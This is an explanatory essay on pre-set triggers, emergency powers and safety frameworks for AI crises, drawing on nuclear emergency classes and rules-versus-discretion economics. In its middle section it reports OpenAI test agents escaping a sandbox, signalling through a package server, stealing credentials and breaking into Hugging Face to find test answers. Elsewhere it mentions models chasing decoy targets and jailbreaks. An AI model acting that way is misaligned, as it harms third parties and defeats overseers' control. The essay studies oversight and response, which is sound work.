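# Deciding in advance: triggers, emergency powers, plans and capacity for AI crises

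## Where the time goes in a crisis response

In emergency management, deciding in advance means that an organisation settles before a crisis what will count as a warning, what action will follow, who will carry it out and what law allows it. Nuclear plant operators use graded emergency levels, stock exchanges have rules that halt trading when prices fall far enough, and pandemic funds tie payouts to published figures. AI developers and governments have begun to write similar arrangements for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

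The case for deciding in advance is mostly that it saves time. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how the US federal government would cope with three emergencies: an AI system that escapes human control, a foreign theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and users who get round a released model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. It looks separately at gaps in detection and gaps in response. In the loss-of-control scenario, some employees of the AI company see the danger coming but do not know whom in government to contact, so the response has not begun even though the danger has been noticed.

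### Five stages

Response time runs from the first detectable sign of danger, even if nobody notices it, to the moment a countermeasure takes effect. It has five stages. Detection lasts until an instrument or a person picks up the sign, interpretation until someone works out what it means, and decision until someone with the responsibility chooses what to do. Legal authorization lasts until that person has the power to order it, and execution lasts until the countermeasure takes effect. In practice the stages overlap, and a response can return to an earlier one when a fix turns out not to have worked.

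Decision and authorization can happen almost entirely before the warning. A trigger is an observable condition, chosen in advance, that starts a set action as soon as it is met, so nobody has to make that decision during the crisis. If the condition depends on a measured quantity, the value that starts the action is the threshold. A playbook is the written plan for who then does what, and in which order. Standing authority is a legal power that an official can use without new legislation. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the US Commerce Department used its existing export control powers in June 2026 to restrict foreign nationals' access to two new models from the developer Anthropic, and lifted the restrictions before the month ended.

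The other stages can only partly be done in advance. People can install monitors beforehand, but the monitors can't detect anything until there is something to detect. They can build an off switch and practise using it (Wasil and colleagues recommend regular drills), but using it will still take time. Interpretation is probably the hardest to do early, because a new kind of danger may not match any condition people wrote down beforehand.

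How much any of this matters depends on the warning window, the time between the first detectable sign and the point after which countermeasures no longer work. A 90-day response is fast enough if the window is a year, but even an eight-day response is too late if the window is a week.

### What a delay costs

Suppose a hazard doubles every d days. After t days it is 2^(t/d) times its original size, so a delay of T days multiplies it by 2^(T/d). The growth during the delay then depends heavily on d:

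| Delay (T) | Growth if d = 120 days | Growth if d = 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1.04 times | 1.18 times |
| 30 days | 1.19 times | 2 times |
| 90 days | 1.68 times | 8 times |
| 180 days | 2.83 times | 64 times |

The 120-day figure is about the doubling time now reported for the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic both gave figures near four months in May and June 2026. The 30-day figure is an assumption that represents a faster takeoff, in which AI systems do much of the work of AI research and so speed up the development of their successors. It is four times the present pace, which is not an extreme choice, since an AI system accelerates research progress tenfold in the scenario that Wasil and colleagues wrote.

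With a doubling time of d = 30 days, cutting a 90-day response to 30 days reduces the growth during the delay from 8 times to 2 times. With d = 120, the same cut reduces it from 1.68 times to 1.19 times, which is useful but would rarely decide the outcome. In general, saving S days divides the growth by 2^(S/d), regardless of which stage the days come from or how long the response originally took. A week saved in the legislature therefore helps as much as a week saved in engineering, and may be much easier to find.

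The formula also gives the length of the warning window. If countermeasures stop working once the hazard has grown k-fold since the first sign, the window is d × log₂(k) days. For k = 8, that is 360 days at the slower pace and 90 at the faster one. A government that needs 120 days to act would have 240 days to spare at the slower pace but, with the same staff and laws, would be 30 days late at the faster one.

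Harm also depends, though, on what a model can reach, how its developer trained it and which safeguards are running, so a model that completes tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach, which the next few paragraphs discuss, gives some evidence of how much the safeguards matter. In preliminary experiments, the company found that its production software and instructions could cut a model's propensity to attack systems outside its test to less than one percent of the baseline. The model's capability was presumably much the same in both set-ups. Harm may also stay near zero for several doublings and then arrive all at once, in which case the table understates the last delay and overstates the earlier ones.

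### The Hugging Face breach, stage by stage

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security holes. It ran them as agents, meaning models that use software tools on their own over many steps, inside a sandbox that was supposed to have no open route to the internet. The agents found a route through Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages. They inferred that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, might hold the solutions to their test, and broke into its systems.

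| Interval (2026) | Length | Main stage | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June to 11 July | 14 days | Interpretation and decision (OpenAI) | Staff investigate an alert and let the test run continue |
| 11 to 16 July | 5 days | Detection, then execution (Hugging Face) | The agents attack from 11 to 13 July; Hugging Face contains the intrusion and discloses it |
| 16 to 20 July | 4 days | Interpretation (both companies) | OpenAI traces the attack to its own models |
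| 19 July, 12:03 to 17:37 UTC | 5 hours 34 minutes | Interpretation and decision (OpenAI) | A new alert arrives; responders begin stopping the runs |
| 19 to 25 July | 6 days | Execution (OpenAI) | OpenAI shuts down the models involved, in steps |
| 23 July to 26 November | 126 days, still open | Legal authorization (US Congress) | A shutdown bill sits in committee |

The most instructive interval came before the attack. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its research network. Responders investigated and correctly found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. Detection and much of the interpretation had worked, but the on-call staff then advised that stopping the run was not required. On 5 July, after the agents' activity caused an Artifactory outage, responders found that somebody had gained administrator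 control of it, took it offline and patched the vulnerabilities they knew of. The cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the public internet again minutes after midnight UTC on 8 July.

If the first detectable sign was the alert of 27 June, Hugging Face's warning window was 14 days and OpenAI's response time, up to the moment responders began stopping runs, was 22. But an internal team had noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access around 26 May. Counting from then, the window was 46 days and the response time 54. Either way, the response took eight days longer than the window allowed. OpenAI acknowledges, in hindsight, that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. A trigger that only stopped the June run might not have been enough, because the pause would have had to last until someone in charge of incident response understood what the message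 board meant. The company briefly suspended the tests in July, but the agents got out again because nobody in that role had yet understood it.

Hugging Face had much less time. Once the agents could run code on one of its machines, they gained administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours, over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reports that the company detected the attack "earlier this week" and has since improved its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it. Two days is quick by ordinary standards, but it is several times longer than the agents needed to gain administrator access.

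On 16 July, Hugging Face did not know whose model had attacked it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. It emerged on 20 July that the two companies had been investigating the same incident. OpenAI approached Hugging Face about stolen credentials it had found while investigating its own network, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced some of them in response to the attack.

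That internal investigation began with the alert of 19 July. In the few hours between the alert and the first order to stop, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's credential store and took control of an underlying machine. One agent solved its assigned test three minutes before responders began to shut the runs down. The full shutdown took days more. Workloads for the main model family were reported shut down by 23 July. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model on 25 July, then found one more version still running on 29 July.

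Legal authorization takes much longer. On 23 July, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The bill was still in committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). In those 126 days, a hazard with d = 120 slightly more than doubles, and one with d = 30 grows about 18-fold. The lack of such a law did not delay the response to this breach, because OpenAI did not need permission to switch off its own models. It would matter if a developer refused to shut down its models or could not see the need.

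### Binding oneself, and what it costs

Speed is one reason to decide early, but economists have another that would hold even if officials could decide instantly. It comes from a long argument over whether a central bank should follow a fixed rule or use its discretion. As Stanley Fischer recounted in 1988, discretion long seemed better because a sensible official could always choose any good policy that a rule would recommend.

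Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed why this fails. Their simplest example is a flood plain on which society would rather have no houses. If the government would never build dams there, nobody would move in. But people know that once the houses exist, the government's best choice will be to protect them, so they build houses and the government then builds dams. The government makes no mistake at any point, yet the result is worse than if it had banned building.

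In their two-period model the government sets policies π₁ and π₂, people make decisions x₁ and x₂, and S measures how well society does. An official who decides case by case takes x₁ as settled when the second period comes, and picks π₂ so that

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0.

The best plan made in advance has one more term on the left-hand side:

(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)].

People anticipate later policy (π₂), and this changes their earlier decisions (x₁). Deciding policy case by case ignores this effect, ∂x₁/∂π₂. If earlier decisions do not depend on later policy, the effect is zero and deciding case by case loses nothing.

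Kydland and Prescott's argument applies only to people who form expectations about what the government will do. A virus does not spread differently because of what a health ministry will do next year, so the case for deciding early about viruses has to rest mainly on speed. But AI developers do form expectations. A company that expects regulators to back down once millions of customers depend on its model has a reason to reach those customers quickly, much as the builders in the flood plain had a reason to build. A rule that the company believes will be enforced would change what it does now, before any emergency.

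The drawback of a rule is that it cannot use information its author did not think of. It can depend on things nobody knows yet, as long as its author names them. Kydland and Prescott make this point in a footnote, where they allow policies to be functions of whatever officials will be able to observe, and a trigger is a rule of this kind. Hugging Face ran into the problem of unanticipated information during its own response. When its staff gave the attackers' commands to commercial AI models for analysis, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not tell a victim from an attacker. The staff switched to an open-weight model, which they could run on their own machines, and Hugging Face now advises other companies to have such a model vetted and ready beforehand.

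An exception for emergencies would defeat much of the purpose of a rule in a crisis plan, because every use of the plan is an emergency and whoever may declare the exception has discretion again. Kydland and Prescott suggest such an exception, which may be reasonable for monetary policy. They write that rules should be simple, so that any departure from them is obvious, and slow to change "in all but emergency situations".

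The procedure that OpenAI adopted after the breach is a compromise. When a severe alert goes out, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to use any further information that arrives. If they cannot conclusively show in that time that the alert is a false positive, the company expects them to pause the activity. The burden of proof now lies with whoever wants to continue, whereas on 27 June it effectively lay with whoever wanted to stop. The new default will lead to pauses over false alarms, which will create pressure to relax it. OpenAI wrote the procedure for itself and can presumably rewrite it, so its staff have to guess how firmly the company will stick to it when a pause is expensive.

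## If-then commitments by AI developers

The 30-minute rule that OpenAI adopted after the Hugging Face breach applies once an alert has gone out. By the time OpenAI adopted it, AI developers had spent almost three years writing if-then commitments, which apply earlier, when a new model first becomes able to do serious harm but has not yet done any. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the idea in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. Under an if-then commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay the model's release or further development until they are ready.

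The delay makes this more than a plan to work on safety, because a missing safeguard then costs the company money and people outside the safety team also have a reason to want it finished. Karnofsky saw if-then commitments as a compromise between people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous. Somebody who expects X next year gets safeguards next year, while somebody who thinks X will never arrive has agreed to little more than some testing. He did not think such commitments suited every risk. Dangers that build up through many small incidents may be too hard to anticipate, and he thought it might be better to watch for them and react.

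### From a threat to a safeguard

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes six candidate tripwires, which are AI capabilities that would trigger a commitment. An AI might guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon, or help a state programme make far worse ones. It might raise a moderately capable state's cyberattacks to the level of the top intelligence services, or greatly speed up the discovery of software vulnerabilities. The last two are making mass persuasion much cheaper and automating AI research itself.

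Karnofsky looked for threats with a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. He also required that the safeguards be difficult, because a developer should install a quick and cheap safeguard as soon as the risk seems somewhat plausible, without needing a commitment. He called the list a sketch and did not claim to have answered every objection to it. He also disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

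The tripwire he worked out most fully is a model that could help a novice make a weapon of mass destruction. Very few people have the expertise to make one, and even fewer also want to use that expertise. A model that advises as well as a human expert would remove the expertise limit for anyone with access to it. In the Carnegie Endowment primer's example, the novice has a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant experience, and the model meets the condition if its advice gives that person a better than 10 percent chance of success.

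The ideal test would be an experiment in which novices try to make and release a weapon, half of them with the model's help and half without, but nobody can run that. Researchers could instead give participants laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless substitute, such as a pathogen that doesn't spread between humans, but this is slow and expensive. They could also have a human expert play the part of the model over a chat service, find the steps where advice makes the most difference, and turn those exchanges into quick automated tests. The cheapest test is a set of questions about biology and chemistry, which was also the most common kind when Karnofsky wrote.

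A model that can't answer the questions in the easy tests almost certainly can't coach a novice through months of laboratory work, but one that answers them all may still be a poor coach. Karnofsky therefore wanted each tripwire to have a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within about a year. A model that passed might still be harmless in the real world, but there would be no practical way left to find out. He argued that the developer should therefore assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability, and act on that assumption.

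The developer would then need two safeguards. It must release the model only in settings where even a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it, including through jailbreaks, which are patterns of dialogue that trick a model into breaking its own rules. It must also store the weights so securely that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse. A developer that can't do both should not release the model or even store it.

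### The margin below the dangerous level

Developers set their tests to trigger somewhat below the level at which a model clearly has the capability, because otherwise they would have to build the safeguards while the danger already existed. How much lower depends on how often they test and how fast their models improve.

Anthropic gave numbers for this in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It measured progress in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in training methods. It promised to test each time effective compute had grown fourfold, and aimed for a test to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the model becomes dangerous. In the worst case, a model narrowly misses the trigger at one test and its effective compute has grown fourfold by the next. It is then at four sixths of the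 dangerous level, which leaves a safety margin of 6/4 = 1.5.

As with the warning window, if effective compute grows g-fold a year, a factor of m lasts ln(m)/ln(g) years. In an example in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it grows ninefold a year. At that rate, a factor of six lasts 298 days, and the factor of 1.5 that remains in the worst case lasts 67 days. If AI progress were twice as fast, which Anthropic equates with 81-fold growth, they would last 149 and 34 days.

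If a company wants to keep training during the L years it takes to build the safeguards, and it tests at every fourfold increase, its margin has to be at least 4 × g^L, where g is the yearly growth factor. For ninefold growth, that is a factor of 12 if the safeguards take half a year and 36 if they take a whole one. Anthropic's margin, a factor of six, was meant to let training continue safely while the company ran its tests. It was too small to cover building the safeguards as well, and Anthropic did not intend it to. If a test triggered and the safeguards were not ready, the company would pause.

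The pause therefore did the work that a much larger margin would otherwise have had to do. Anthropic described its next level of safeguards in September 2023 and switched them on 20 months later. At ninefold a year, effective compute grows almost 39-fold in that time. (The ninefold rate is an illustration, and some of those months may have gone on other work, so this is a rough guide.)

A year into the policy, Anthropic reported that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one field to establish the factor of six, because it could not make such predictions confidently with its methods. It had also finished its most recent tests three days late and left out some basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, an omission that can make a model look weaker than it is. The company judged that none of this had posed more than minimal risk. In the new version of October 2024, it replaced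 the fixed factor of six with an informal estimate of how further progress would affect the results.

### Three frameworks as first written

OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. All three companies had adopted something like Karnofsky's if-then form, but the content of their commitments differed greatly.

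| First version | Condition (X) | Safeguards (Y) | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A model reaches the capabilities linked to the next AI Safety Level (ASL) | Detailed for ASL-2 and ASL-3, mostly undefined from ASL-4 | Pause training and release until the safeguards are ready |
| OpenAI, 2023 | A model scores "high" or "critical" in one of four risk categories | Tighter security for the weights, and whatever brings the score down | No release above "medium" and no further development above "high", both scored after safeguards |
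| Google DeepMind, 2024 | A model reaches a Critical Capability Level | A menu of options, from which the company chooses case by case | Put the model on hold, or use additional protocols such as more precise tests |

Google DeepMind's version was the loosest. If a model reached the company's warning level before the safeguards were ready, the company could respond by improving its tests, without pausing development or deployment. It also planned to decide which safeguards each level required, but had not yet done so. In the rules-versus-discretion debate's terms, the company had fixed the condition in advance but kept its discretion over the response.

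OpenAI's version is less strict than it looks, because the company scores the model after adding safeguards. A model with critical capabilities could go ahead if OpenAI judged that the safeguards had made the remaining risk low enough. Anthropic had the clearest promise to stop, but the standard it had promised to meet from ASL-4 upwards had not yet been written.

### When models came near the thresholds

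Under Anthropic's October 2024 policy, the company could keep its existing safeguards only if it made a positive case that a model was still far enough from the threshold. By May 2025, it could no longer make that case for weapons advice, so it switched on its ASL-3 safeguards. These include classifiers, which are separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous content.

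Nobody had shown that the models were dangerous. Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on the policy, recalled the decision in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). More than nine months later, after a randomized trial, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time the results come in.

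Anthropic acted on the condition as its policy required, and arguably at the right time, but whether it kept its commitment on safeguards is less clear. On 14 May 2025, the company amended its ASL-3 security standard, which had covered all but the most sophisticated insiders working for a state, to exclude all sophisticated insiders. It said that few employees would be able to steal a model, and that someone trying to build a weapon was more likely to get help through a jailbreak that works on every request than from stolen weights. That seems reasonable, but Karnofsky adds that some colleagues had believed the standard did cover employees with authorized access to the weights, and that this would have been unrealistic in the time they had. Under the original form of the commitment, a developer whose safeguards are not ready has to delay, but it can avoid the delay by redefining the safeguards.

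In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply its commitments to GPT-6 Astra, an unreleased model. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI said it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level of cyber capability. It based this conclusion on expert assessments and test results from the previous few days. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began rolling out the model on 3 September.

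Before the release, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to strengthen isolation, network controls and monitoring, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*. The company also tested whether Astra would pursue forbidden systems when its task was hard. Astra kept to its task, whereas an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, pursued decoy targets in 56 percent of comparable tests run without the usual production safeguards. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of prohibited cyber requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. Only a small group of testers would get the advanced cyber functions at first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may mistakenly slow or stop ordinary users' legitimate tasks, including those unrelated to security.

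According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a Critical model requires stronger safeguards during development and before release. OpenAI kept its commitment by that standard. The 2023 version is stricter, because it would have required a model that began at "critical" to drop two levels, to "medium", before release. Astra failed to refuse about one prohibited request in twelve. Other safeguards may catch some of those, and the 2023 text did mention restricting a model to trusted parties as one way of lowering the score. But OpenAI released Astra broadly and restricted only its strongest cyber functions. Under the 2023 text, OpenAI itself would have judged whether these measures were enough for a "medium" rating.

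The designation came 25 days after OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level, and the release came only two days after the designation, so the safeguards had to be mostly ready before the company officially met its own condition. This is how an early warning should work, and Anthropic did something similar in 2025, when doubt was enough to start the safeguards. Four weeks from warning to release is very short next to Anthropic's 20 months, although OpenAI had already begun tightening its controls after the Hugging Face breach.

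That breach points to a different weakness, which is that a model can do real damage without meeting the top threshold. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems more than seven weeks before OpenAI designated any model as Critical. This does not mean that OpenAI misapplied its threshold, because breaking into one company is well short of defeating many well-protected systems.

### Anthropic changes its pledge to pause

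Anthropic replaced its policy on 24 February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original committed the company to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) divides the safeguards into those the company plans to adopt whatever its competitors do and those it thinks the whole industry would have to adopt to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following the second list unilaterally.

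Anthropic still promises, in an appendix, to delay in two situations. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, Anthropic will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good. "Highly capable" roughly means that the model can dramatically speed up AI research, so a model that is dangerous only because it could advise on weapons would not trigger either promise.

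This leaves out the case in which a competitor is close behind and careless. Anthropic rewrote the policy with that case in mind, because it thought the case had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. The new version also shifts the burden of proof. In 2025, uncertainty about a model was enough to bring in the safeguards. Both 2026 pledges apply only if there is clear or strong evidence about what other companies are doing, so Anthropic can avoid a delay when it is uncertain about its competitors.

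Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. The danger to society depends on what all developers do, and if only the careful ones stop, the careless ones set the pace and the careful ones can no longer do research on the strongest models. The company had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act. But tests of dangerous capabilities were too immature to show clearly whether a model had crossed one, so the company would struggle to convince others. Governments had also moved slowly and turned towards competitiveness. Finally, some safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which judged security against the most capable state attackers to be "currently not possible".

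Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and had pushed for it for about a year, is blunter on this last point. Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed thieves by then, short of a pause that might last years or restrictions with much the same effect. He thought that if one company paused when it couldn't prove its models were dangerous, it would mostly look like crying wolf. The unreachable goal also harmed the work in the meantime, because staff had to choose between trying desperate long shots and making ordinary improvements while hoping the deadline wouldn't arrive.

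The measurement problem is real, but it supports some parts of the change better than others. Two weeks before the new version, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this was increasingly hard to rule out with confidence and that its assessment was more subjective than it would like. It has since rewritten its research threshold twice. In the July 2026 version, a model meets the threshold if the company's models could replace all its research staff at up to five times the cost, or if AI progress runs at double the earlier rate and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic still notes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". But a company that can't tell whether a model is dangerous could respond with more caution, as Anthropic did in 2025, so doubt about the measurement doesn't justify a weaker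 promise without the argument about competitors.

In 2024, Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer offered a different way of dealing with careless competitors. A company could write an escape clause into its policy, using language that METR had suggested. To use the clause, the company would first have to exhaust its other options, then tell its employees, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe, and accept responsibility for continuing. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it will describe any gaps between its own safeguards and its recommendations for the industry. These reports are more regular and more detailed than a single admission, but probably less embarrassing, and the clause relied on embarrassment to discourage companies from using it.

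Since April 2026, the policy has also stated that the appendix does not stop Anthropic from pausing in other cases, and that the company would strongly consider doing so. Anthropic called this a clarification. The company could already pause whenever it chose, so the statement adds no commitment, although it makes a later refusal to consider a pause harder to defend.

### Can a company bind itself?

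Critics mainly object that a commitment doesn't bind a developer that can rewrite it. Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example illustrates the same problem. In 2023, Anthropic had good reasons to promise a pause, since the promise might influence its competitors, its own staff and future laws. By 2026, most of that influence was in the past and the drawbacks of an actual pause were close, so dropping the promise looked better than keeping it. This could happen without anyone acting in bad faith. But people who foresee it will discount such promises from the start, so the promises will have less influence.

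The formal rules do little to stop Anthropic from changing its policy. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body within the company's governance. No regulator or other outsider has to agree. Kydland and Prescott wanted rules that are slow to change, but Anthropic may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. It issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last five months of that period. Most of the changes were small, and some added oversight. The company recorded all of them in a public log, so outsiders can see what changed.

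Karnofsky argues against rigid promises. He regrets that the original policy gave the impression that Anthropic was binding itself irrevocably, and he thinks the company is responsible for that impression. The company always had the right to revise the policy, and he says that a voluntary pause by a few companies was never a core goal. He thinks people should judge each revision on its merits: "It should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons". A promise that turns out to be wrong can lead a company to follow its wording but ignore its purpose, or take skilled people away from more useful safety work.

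He also points out that a policy can change behaviour without being unbreakable, as long as failing to meet it would be embarrassing. His main evidence is Anthropic's classifiers. Making a model resist jailbreaks needed cooperation from teams across the company that had other priorities, and he doubts that they would have cooperated without the policy. He is less sure that the result was worth all the effort. He is an insider with a stake in the answer, but his account is specific and fits the order of events.

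It also fits the critics' view, however. Anthropic kept its commitment to implement the ASL-3 safeguards, which it reports it could do at reasonable cost, but gave up the commitment that might have delayed its development by years. OpenAI's two-week pause falls between these cases, and it came soon after a public breach that would have put pressure on the company with or without a framework. The record so far therefore supports voluntary commitments that require moderately expensive work, but no company has yet kept one that required it to fall behind its competitors. Karnofsky himself warned in 2024 that nobody should expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities.

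Other critics think the whole approach was a distraction. They argue that talented people spent years on tests and company policies when they could have been persuading lawmakers to slow AI development directly, for example through liability for harm or limits on new data centres. Defenders reply that direct attempts to slow AI have achieved even less, while several governments now require large developers to publish safety frameworks of the kind the companies first wrote for themselves. Both sides agree that political support for slowing down has been weak, so it is hard to know what the critics' alternative would have achieved.

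### Commitments nobody wrote at the time

One response to developers' shifting promises is the proposal for retroactive if-then commitments, under which companies would act as if they had signed the commitments people would have written in 2020, before getting used to powerful models. According to the proposal, a reasonable person in 2020 would have wanted a pause once AI systems showed what looks like deceptive behaviour, or pretended to share their developers' goals. It argues that models have since done this, and have met or nearly met the other conditions on its list. It concludes that developers should pause until safety researchers at least agree on the right safeguards and the companies have fully implemented them.

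The argument is right that people adjust to gradual change. Each new model is only somewhat more capable than the last, so the change may never look alarming on any given day, even if the total change over six years would have alarmed almost everyone at the start. A written condition is meant to protect against this.

But a trigger has to be fixed in advance, and the author chose these conditions knowing what models had since done, which makes it easy to pick ones that models have met. The wording is also very loose. "What looks like" deception could cover anything from a single odd answer in an artificial test to a long campaign to mislead a company's staff, and the condition doesn't specify how often the behaviour must occur or who decides. Models meet the condition as literally worded, but only because it requires so little. The author counts another milestone as met because the result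 was close enough to be ambiguous, while conceding that the model technically did not score well enough to qualify. The conditions were therefore never precise enough for somebody to have checked them on a particular day and counted them as met.

The author replies that precision hardly matters, because a developer should stop when a system looks potentially dangerous, without waiting until it definitely is. Anthropic in 2025 and OpenAI in August 2026 both acted on roughly that principle, but their responses were limited. Anthropic applied particular safeguards, and OpenAI paused briefly and tightened its controls. The retroactive proposal would halt development until researchers agree, which may take a very long time. The more disruptive an action is, the more precisely people will want to know when it is required, but the proposal combines the most disruptive action with the vaguest condition.

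Anthropic wrote one such condition early and later relaxed it. In 2023, it made a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own a threshold for stricter safeguards. In October 2024, it turned this threshold into a checkpoint that leads only to more testing and faster preparation. The company explained that it had set the threshold partly to have something in place while it learned more about the threat, and that it no longer thought the abilities it had first described called for ASL-3 safeguards. A supporter of retroactive commitments would see this as the kind of drift they worry about. It could equally be that Anthropic learned its first guess was too cautious. In that case, a commitment imagined for 2020, when less was known, would probably have been a worse guess.

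A more defensible version would hold companies to the dated texts they published. For example, an outside auditor could apply OpenAI's scoring rule of December 2023 to Astra as released in September 2026 and judge whether the model's risk after safeguards was "medium". OpenAI's 2023 framework already provided for independent audits of its scores.

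## Emergency levels at nuclear power plants

An auditor applying OpenAI's 2023 text to Astra would still have to decide what "medium" risk means. US nuclear plants have spent more than four decades writing emergency conditions that require much less judgment. An instrument reading determines which of four emergency classes the plant is in. The operator must then call state and local officials, who tell people nearby what to do.

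The classes come from the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's *Emergency Classification* describes them roughly as follows:

| Class | Situation | What the declaration starts |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual event | Something could reduce the plant's safety | Operations staff get ready and take the first steps |
| Alert | Safety is, or could be, substantially worse | Emergency staff stand by, and outside authorities get current information |
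| Site area emergency | Functions that protect the public have failed or probably will | Emergency centres fill up, monitoring teams go out, and evacuation staff take up their posts |
| General emergency | The core has suffered serious damage or soon will, and radioactive material may escape | Protective actions for the public begin, following a plan |

The trigger for a class is an emergency action level, a reading or event that staff can observe. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, publishes a model set, and each plant adapts it to its own equipment. The NRC's *Emergency Response Planning and Preparedness for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2025) endorsed the 2024 edition. Under the previous edition, the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Development of Emergency Action Levels for Non-Passive Reactors* (2012), a plant that is running or still hot is in a site area emergency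 if it loses all alternating-current power for more than 15 minutes. Each threshold has to lie within the range its instrument can measure, because staff can't easily tell an off-scale reading from a broken instrument.

Many of the levels depend on the state of three barriers between the radioactive material in the core and the outside: the metal cladding around the fuel, the reactor's cooling system, and the containment building. If the cladding or the cooling system is lost or potentially lost, the plant is in an alert. If any two barriers are lost or potentially lost, it is in a site area emergency. A general emergency requires the loss of two and at least the potential loss of the third.

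### From a hot core to an evacuation

Suppose a pipe breaks in a pressurized water reactor, the most common US type, and staff can't close off the leak. Sensors at the top of the core track its temperature. Plants may set their own temperature thresholds, but the Nuclear Energy Institute offers 700 °F and 1,200 °F as defaults.

| What happens | Effect on the barriers | Class |
|---|---|---|
| The leak is large enough to need emergency cooling | Cooling system lost | Alert |
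| Emergency cooling fails, and the sensors pass 700 °F | Cladding potentially lost | Site area emergency |
| The sensors pass 1,200 °F | Cladding lost | Site area emergency |
| Staff try to restore cooling, without effect for 15 minutes | Containment potentially lost | General emergency |

The plant has 15 minutes after the readings become available to classify the event and declare it. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, it must then be able to notify state and local authorities within another 15 minutes. When the danger is urgent, those authorities should be able to alert the public about 15 minutes after that. The three limits add up to about 45 minutes, which puts the public alert about an hour after the sensors first pass 1,200 °F if staff begin trying to restore cooling at once. The plant notifies the NRC immediately after the state and local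 agencies, and no later than an hour after the declaration, so the people who can order an evacuation don't have to wait for the regulator.

The staff are not supposed to use all of this time. If it becomes clear after five minutes that the attempt to restore cooling will fail, they should declare the general emergency then. They also have to check that a reading is real, for instance against a second instrument, without delaying the declaration.

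At a general emergency the plant recommends protective actions. A typical first recommendation is that everyone within two miles should leave, along with people up to five miles downwind, while others in the ten-mile planning zone prepare or stay indoors. The Environmental Protection Agency's guide for evacuating or sheltering is a dose of 1 to 5 rem, according to RadResponder's *Shelter & Evacuation*. (The average American receives about 0.6 rem a year from all sources.)

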